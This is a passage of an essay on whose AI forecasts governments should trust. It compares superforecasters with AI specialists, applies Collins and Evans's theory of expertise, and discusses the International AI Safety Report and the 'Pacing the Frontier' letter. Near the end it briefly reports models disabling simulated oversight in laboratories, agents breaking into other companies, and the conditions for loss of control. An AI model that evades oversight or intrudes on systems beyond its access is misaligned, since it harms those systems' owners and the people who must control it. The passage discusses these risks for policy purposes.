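The Olympiad result counts as a yes, so the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² and the specialists' is (0.086 − 1)². The same formula gives the scores the two groups' extinction forecasts would earn if humanity survives to 2100.

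| Group | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Brier score | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Brier score if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.38% | 0.00001 |
| AI specialists | 8.6% | 0.835 | 3% | 0.0009 |

Both groups' scores on the Olympiad question are terrible compared with superforecasters' average on the institute's leaderboard, which *AI forecasting in 2026* gives as 0.081. But one question does little to separate the groups. If each had averaged 0.081 on the other 37 questions, adding the Olympiad would raise the superforecasters' average to 0.104 and the specialists' to 0.101.

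The four AI results together are probably stronger evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress than a single result, but much weaker than four independent results would be, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' for each result, and multiplying the four ratios, gives about 65. If the results were independent, a reader who began with no preference should now think the specialists' view about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters'.

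Forecasts of extinction cannot be tested in a comparable way. If AI destroys humanity, nobody will be left to compute the score. If it does not, the superforecasters will score better by less than 0.001, and the specialists could fairly say that a 3% danger usually passes. We can observe only one world, but about 112 like it would have to reach 2100 safely before the evidence favoured the superforecasters' 0.38% over the specialists' 3% by 20 to 1.

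The institute found almost no correlation between the tournament participants' accuracy on the short questions that had resolved and their beliefs about existential risk. The Olympiad result is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress than most superforecasters did in 2022, but it is very little help in deciding whose estimate for 2100 to use.

### The expert panel in 2026

Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel uses "expert" broadly. According to an early description, it included 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, most of whom would have only referred expertise on how to train a model.

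In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date means an even chance by then if it happens at all, so the expert forecasts imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

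Panelists were also forecasting what other panelists would say. The institute had earlier revised its first report on the panel and the accompanying post, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out an error involving a question framed this way.

AI progress has repeatedly exceeded the panel's short-run forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that its median expert appeared to be "substantially underestimating" progress. This conclusion rests mainly on one test, and a comment on the post notes that 33% meant five problems out of 15. But the 2022 tournament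 results and the next case also suggest that forecasts have been too low.

In April 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's stricter measure, which requires 80% success, was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

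### Kinds of meta-expertise

A minister who has these numbers must still decide whose to use. Collins and Evans addressed that kind of choice in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), which describes several forms of meta-expertise. A later book by Collins, quoted in Carl Mitcham's *Defending Expertise* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016), refers to this skill as "choosing between experts and their expertises."

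| Meta-expertise | What the judge relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous discrimination | What anybody learns about people by living among them | A voter who notices that a politician is dodging a question |
| Local discrimination | Long acquaintance with particular people or institutions | The Cumbrian farmers' distrust of Sellafield |
| Technical connoisseurship | Long exposure to a specialism's results, without practising it | An art critic who does not paint |
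| Downward discrimination | Knowing more about the specialism than the person under judgement | A physicist who spots a beginner's mistake |
| Referred expertise | Having contributed to a different specialism | The managers of the gravitational-wave project |

People can use ubiquitous and local discrimination without understanding any of the technical argument, but the other kinds require some technical knowledge. Downward discrimination is reliable only when the judge knows more than the person being judged, because someone who knows less can easily mistake good work for nonsense.

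Collins and Evans also considered three criteria that an outsider might use to pick an expert: credentials, track record and experience. Credentials would exclude the hill farmers. A track record is better evidence, but many experts have no measured record, and in a new dispute nobody does. They preferred experience, because someone who has never worked in a field or talked at length with the people who do has no basis for a specialist judgement about it, even with credentials.

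For AI, the criteria favor different groups. Superforecasters have the best track record, since they are selected for accuracy, but they were tested mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that closed within a year or two. AI specialists have the experience, but some have an unflattering measured record. American Scientist's reviewer anticipated this kind of problem. He thought the scheme made sense when one specialty was plainly relevant, but worked less well when several competed. He cited the American litigation over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, in which judges had to choose among epidemiology, animal experiments, chemistry and the pooling of earlier studies before they could choose among experts.

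### What superforecasters are experts in

*Rethinking Expertise* came out before the tournaments that made superforecasters known, so applying its categories to them extends the theory. Their best claim is to contributory expertise in forecasting itself, a skill that they practise and others can measure. They know how to start from the frequency of similar events, make small revisions as news arrives, and keep related probabilities consistent. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested leading language models on 464 questions from Metaculus. The models appeared to beat the site's ordinary crowd but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters, which suggests that the experts had something the crowd lacked.

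It is less clear whether they also have meta-expertise. A superforecaster facing two AI specialists who disagree can check each one's record, consistency and interests. These are ubiquitous discriminations, and she may make them more carefully than most people. But the tournament did not measure how well participants judge between specialists. They had to give their own probabilities, which a good forecaster can do without deciding which specialist to trust. To test meta-expertise directly, someone could collect technical disputes in machine learning that experiments later settled, give forecasters the arguments as they stood at the time, and ask them who was right. If superforecasters picked the winner more often than other educated readers, they would have a skill that a minister could use. The disputes would have to be obscure, so that nobody remembered the answer.

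Testing whether superforecasters have interactional expertise in AI would require an Imitation Game with machine learning researchers as judges, and nobody appears to have run one with them. The tournament offers some evidence, because participants had to predict the answers of the other superforecasters and the experts as well as give their own forecasts. Hadshar reports that superforecasters predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts did. This does not establish fluency, since a person can learn that specialists tend to say 3% without being able to follow their reasons, but it counts against the suspicion that superforecasters had not heard what the specialists thought.

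Before his work with Collins on expertise, Evans studied economists who use computer models to forecast the British economy, and published the results in *Macroeconomic Forecasting* (1999). The models are sets of equations fitted to past data, but the equations don't produce a forecast by themselves. The economists have to make assumptions about future taxes or the price of oil, and they adjust the output by hand where they think the equations are wrong. A published forecast therefore combines the model with the economists' judgement, and when it turns out wrong, they can blame an assumption and keep the theory.

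AI forecasters also have to decide when to overrule a model, the simplest of which is a trend line. At the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.2 months, 1.5 hours in April 2026 would become about 6 hours by the end of December. Panelists who answered 3.4 or 3.5 hours were in effect betting that the trend would slow sharply. Such a bet can be right, because exponential trends do end. But judging when this one will end requires knowing what drives it, such as how much computing power the companies can still buy, and a general talent for forecasting does not supply that knowledge. An economist who overrules her model because she knows what firms are planning is using contributory expertise, whereas a superforecaster who forecasts below a trend line because trends usually fall short is using referred expertise. The tournament's results suggest that using referred expertise in this way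 has made AI forecasts less accurate.

### Short questions and distant ones

Many people who respect forecasters' records doubt that those records apply to extinction. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* finds none of the published forecasts of existential risk reliable, though its author readily adopts the crowd's prediction on most questions. It cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasts, and so no way to know whether people who forecast the next year well can also forecast the next century.

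Forecasters learn from feedback on short-term questions. Somebody who says 70% a hundred times finds out whether about 70 of the events happened. She would need thousands of similar questions to learn whether her 0.4% should have been 0.04%. Karger said that most research on good forecasting uses events with a real chance of between 20% and 80%. Estimates of small probabilities can also change with the format of the question. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of its employees thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants, because they were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view, but the institute had not tested that.

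Whether AI will cause extinction is also a reflexive historical question, because the answer depends partly on how governments respond to the danger, and no base rate covers their response. The groups did agree where base rates exist, and both put the risk of extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004%. This suggests that the specialists don't simply exaggerate every danger.

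In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the forecasting researchers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. They proposed adding other measures, including how well a forecaster predicts other people's judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute used this measure in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to reward answers to questions that could not be resolved for decades, on the theory that people who understand others' views probably see the subject more clearly. Some evidence links higher scores on this measure to greater accuracy on questions that resolve soon. In the tournament, people with higher scores gave lower probabilities of extinction.

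This is not enough, because predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting events, and people who share a mistaken view will score well by predicting one another's answers. Hadshar acknowledges that superforecasters won on this measure only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community that has talked about forecasting for years, so they may know each other well. Only five AI specialists reached the top fifth of scorers. Their median estimate of extinction risk was 0.24%, well below the 3% of specialists as a whole, but five people are too few to support a conclusion.

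The forecasters' better reply is that everyone who makes policy on AI already relies on some forecast, usually an unstated one. Karger pointed out that when legislators hold hearings on a risk, they assume it is large enough to matter but rarely say how large. The institute spent about six months writing definitions, so that two people who say "3%" mean the same event, and it kept the forecasters' answers. When more of the questions come due in 2030, it can check whether the people who were more accurate over eight years tend to share a particular view of the longer run. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

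Karger would not say which group to trust. He advised policymakers to work out their decision with each group's numbers, and to worry about which to trust only if the decision changes. Sometimes both groups lead to the same answer. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity. The superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second only when the institute asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on these threats.

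## The International AI Safety Report and advice to governments

Before a minister can test a decision against each group's numbers, she needs to know who the groups are and how far their members agree. The 2002 paper did not say who should tell her. Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel later suggested that the paper met a hostile reception partly because it had not discussed the institutions that would mediate between science and society. In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), Collins and Evans proposed such an institution, a committee called the Owls. Nobody has set one up for AI, but since 2023 governments have sponsored the International AI Safety Report, which does part of the same job.

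### Choosing scientific values

Elective modernism is Collins and Evans's name for the choice to value science for how scientists try to behave, whatever they produce. The usual defence of science, which points to its results, doesn't help in a live dispute, where many of the experts will turn out to have been wrong. In *Populism and Science*, Collins and Evans (2019) instead say that it is simply better to look for ways to show that a claim is wrong than not to look, and better to judge the claim without regard to who made it. They give no further proof, though they invite doubters to imagine a society with the opposite aspirations. The sociologist Robert Merton had listed some of these values decades earlier, but he defended them because he thought they made science effective.

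On this view, scientists, like judges or a free press, make it harder for a government to do whatever it wants but do not govern. A government may overrule even a strong consensus of experts if it says openly that it is doing so. Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, quotes the book's rule that technical advisers should not exaggerate their certainty to influence a decision, and that politicians should not demand firm conclusions when the experts have none.

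In *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, a review of the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that a believer in oracles could argue the same way, saying that surely we prefer the opinion of people who consult the gods to that of people who ignore them. Shalizi thinks the appeal to observation works only if looking at the world is more informative than reading entrails, which is the kind of claim Collins and Evans avoid making. He also criticises their advice that governments should keep relying on macroeconomic forecasters despite their dismal record, and suggests designing policies that do not depend on predictions.

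His suggestion suits AI, where the forecasting record is also poor. Elective modernism gives a minister a reason to prefer forecasters who publish their reasoning and look for their own mistakes, but not a reason to rely heavily on their numbers.

### The Owls

Shields (2020), in *Do Democracies Need KnOWLedge*, explains that the name "Owls" comes from a classification of people as birds, based on an analogy borrowed from the physicist Richard Feynman. Eagles are scientists, hawks are scientific fundamentalists, vultures are philosophers who act as apologists for science, and owls are people who understand the social analysis of science. Shalizi says the committee's members would be sociologists of science and a few sociologically minded scientists.

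The Owls would tell a government what the specialists on a question agree on and how strongly they agree, and leave the decision to politicians. Caudill says that Collins and Evans regard the strength of a consensus as a social scientific fact, because it is a fact about a group of people. They think the scientists involved are badly placed to judge it, since they believe in their own work and champion it fiercely. First Wave authors recognised only scientific truth, whereas Collins and Evans write that there are now "grades of consensus". Collins and colleagues wrote in 2017 that social scientists are experts on the nature of consensus, not on what the scientists have found.

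The Owls would also have to spot manufactured disputes. Weinel studied one in South Africa, where Thabo Mbeki's government delayed providing AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby, saying that scientists were still arguing about its safety. Caudill lists Weinel's four conditions for a genuine scientific controversy, and a controversy that fails any of them is counterfeit. The claims must belong to the domain of science, the people making them must have relevant expertise, experts must still be arguing among themselves, and somebody must have done scientific work to support the challenge.

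Weinel's conditions fit the dispute over whether people could lose control of AI, though he did not write about AI himself. The claims concern how computer systems behave, pioneers of machine learning disagree about them, and the argument continues. The fourth condition is the least clearly met, because experiments bear on the early steps of the argument but not the last one. Still, the controversy looks genuine, so a minister who calls the danger either a proven fact or an invented scare is misreporting what experts think.

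Shields doubts that the Owls could be neutral, points out that a consensus can be wrong, and considers it elitist to draw the committee from two occupations. Shalizi likes the proposal but doubts that anyone can cleanly separate judging a controversy from judging the science. This doubt is serious for AI because, to report how strongly specialists agree about loss of control, an Owl would first have to decide whether a computer vision researcher counts as a specialist, and the grade would depend on that decision. Neutrality would also be a problem. Collins is about as well qualified to be an Owl as anyone, yet he has said that critics of AI should produce as many demonstrations of its failures as they can.

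### Who writes the report

The governments that attended the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI. Britain commissioned it and appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair. The first edition came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report says that Britain also commissioned the second edition and that its secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute. The UK government (2025) has agreed to provide the secretariat until countries settle on a long-term international home.

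The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) laid down rules for the first edition. They gave the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Governments nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts, and members who still disagreed with a near-final version could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The authors had to say where experts agreed, and where and why they disagreed, but were not allowed to recommend policies.

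The second edition has a similar structure. The chair had ultimate responsibility, the writers had full discretion over the content, and the panel gave only technical feedback. The report lists 29 countries that nominated panel members, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The list includes China but not the United States, where companies develop most of the leading models.

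More than 30 people from universities, think tanks and research organisations such as Epoch AI wrote the report, and none lists an employer that builds leading models. Most of the 24 senior advisers are computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but they also include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, so the contributors disagreed considerably about how dangerous AI is. Collins and Evans would have chosen many sociologists and a few computer scientists.

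Collins and Evans would probably have chosen a different chair for the report. Bengio's warnings about AI don't count against his knowledge of machine learning, but they make him a party to the dispute he is summarising. The Owls were meant to replace people in that position as judges of a consensus.

### Progress to 2030 and loss of control

For progress to 2030, Bengio and colleagues use four scenarios that the OECD developed.

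| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on a computer and on the web | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
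| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and say there is little expert consensus about which is most likely. The Owls would make this sort of statement, since a minister needs to know when specialists disagree. On a narrower question, Bengio and colleagues also report who disagrees and by how much. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters.

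The wording could have used more checking. A summary says that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures appear to assume fivefold growth a year, but at that rate 125-fold growth would take three years and 3,000-fold growth about five.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Experts disagree about the overall risk because they disagree about each of these conditions, so a government can use them to decide what to watch.

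However, the report is vague about the strength of each opinion. It says that "some" experts find human extinction plausible and that "others" consider such outcomes implausible. It cites six works for the first view and four for the second, but a minister can't tell from this how many specialists hold either view or what they specialise in. The Owls would have had to find this out, and the surveys of machine learning authors would have been a start, despite their faults.

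The report covers evidence from before December 2025, and some of it was soon out of date. Experts had given even odds that models would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier. Bengio and colleagues had described models disabling simulated oversight in laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. These break-ins seem to fall well short of the report's definition of loss of control, but they happened outside a laboratory. A committee that grades consensus on AI would have to revise its grades more than once a year.

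Bengio and colleagues say they make no specific policy recommendations, and they mostly avoid them. However, they call it "essential" to plan for several scenarios. This is sensible and close to Shalizi's advice, but it is still advice about policy. How much to spend on preparing for an unlikely scenario depends on what else a government could do with the money.

### Which risks the report covers

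The first edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second leaves these out to focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, though it keeps chapters on jobs and human autonomy. Bengio says in his foreword that he and his colleagues narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, but he doesn't say whom they consulted. He argues that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report complements the work of others, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

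Governments had therefore chosen the general subject at Bletchley, and the report's leaders decided which parts of it to keep. Under the 2024 rules, that decision belonged to the chair. As in Cumbria, the choice of question largely settled who counted as an expert. Someone who studies data centres' water use had relevant expertise for the first edition and much less for the second, although her knowledge had not changed. A person who wants to know how a data centre will affect her town's water supply is asking a different question from whether AI will escape human control, and she has not misunderstood that risk.

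The disagreement about framing appears even in the report's forewords. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that for his country and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to data and computing power is essential. A study of loss of control does not address these concerns. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, had already found that the original project was narrow in scope and involved a limited range of stakeholders.

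A division of labour is still reasonable, because a report on every harm from AI would probably treat most of them badly. It is harder to settle who should decide which harms the report covers. Collins and colleagues insist, against Jasanoff, that their approach continues the debate about framing instead of ignoring it. If so, the scope of the report is a political choice, and a machine learning researcher has no special authority to make it.

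The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the UN panel record dissenting opinions and let an advisory council amend the wording of reports by a two-thirds majority, to encourage political buy-in. Voting on the wording for that reason would let politics change the experts' answers. Collins and Evans's theory suggests instead that governments and the public should choose the questions, and that people who know the subject should word the findings.

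### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. A day later there were more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the letter does not ask for a pause and that the signatories disagree among themselves.

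The letter makes several claims, and its signatories do not have the same standing on all of them.

| What the letter says | The signatories' standing |
|---|---|
| Leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research | Experience-based experts, if they work on or near that research |
| AI may improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it | Contributory experts, if they study how to understand or control models |
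| Every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone | Firsthand knowledge of their own company, but none in particular of countries |
| The US government should help build tools for slowing down | Citizens or stakeholders |

On the first claim, some signatories know things that almost nobody outside their companies knows. But AI companies also employ lawyers and sales staff, so working at one is not evidence that someone has trained a model. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, shows that 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have had good reasons, but the public cannot check their experience.

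The signatories also have a stake in the outcome. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that all of them slow down but would lose ground by doing so alone. Government help with coordination would solve that problem. It might also protect the leading companies from newcomers, or cost employees with shares a lot of money, so it is hard to say which outcome would serve the signatories' interests. They are still experts despite having a stake, as ICI was in the case of its kerosene, and that stake gives them a reason to be heard in the political phase, alongside everyone else whom AI will affect.

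Politicians can easily blur the two kinds of standing. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) cites warnings "from the people building them" and calls for mandatory rules on AI. The builders' experience is a good reason to believe them about what their models did in testing, but not a reason to prefer mandatory rules to voluntary ones. The petition's signatories had asked only for the means to slow down. Whether those means would work is another technical question, and people who have inspected chip factories or monitored arms treaties may know more about it than most of the signatories.

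### When companies supply the evidence

A critic can object that nobody can keep the technical and political phases apart when the companies supply both the evidence and many of the experts. Some of Bengio and colleagues' evidence on AI in cyberattacks comes from the companies' own security analyses, and developers run many of the tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 18 industry reviewers of the draft. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers have incentives to withhold important information.

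Collins and Evans accept that the separation cannot be complete. In a passage Caudill quotes, they call a science free of outside political influence a goal "as unattainable as 'perfect' democracy or justice", but they think it should still guide what people do. A judge who knows she has prejudices tries to set them aside, and would be a worse judge if she stopped trying. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company can report a test result that embarrasses her employer, or one that weakens the case for a slowdown she supports, and say separately what she wants the government to do.

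This is a good answer about the engineer's conduct, but it helps the government less, because the International AI Safety Report cannot assess tests that a company keeps secret. Governments would have to obtain the results, by law or by agreement, and let people outside the company try to repeat them. Elective modernism supports such a demand because its first value is trying to show that a claim is wrong, which outsiders cannot do with a result they are not allowed to see.
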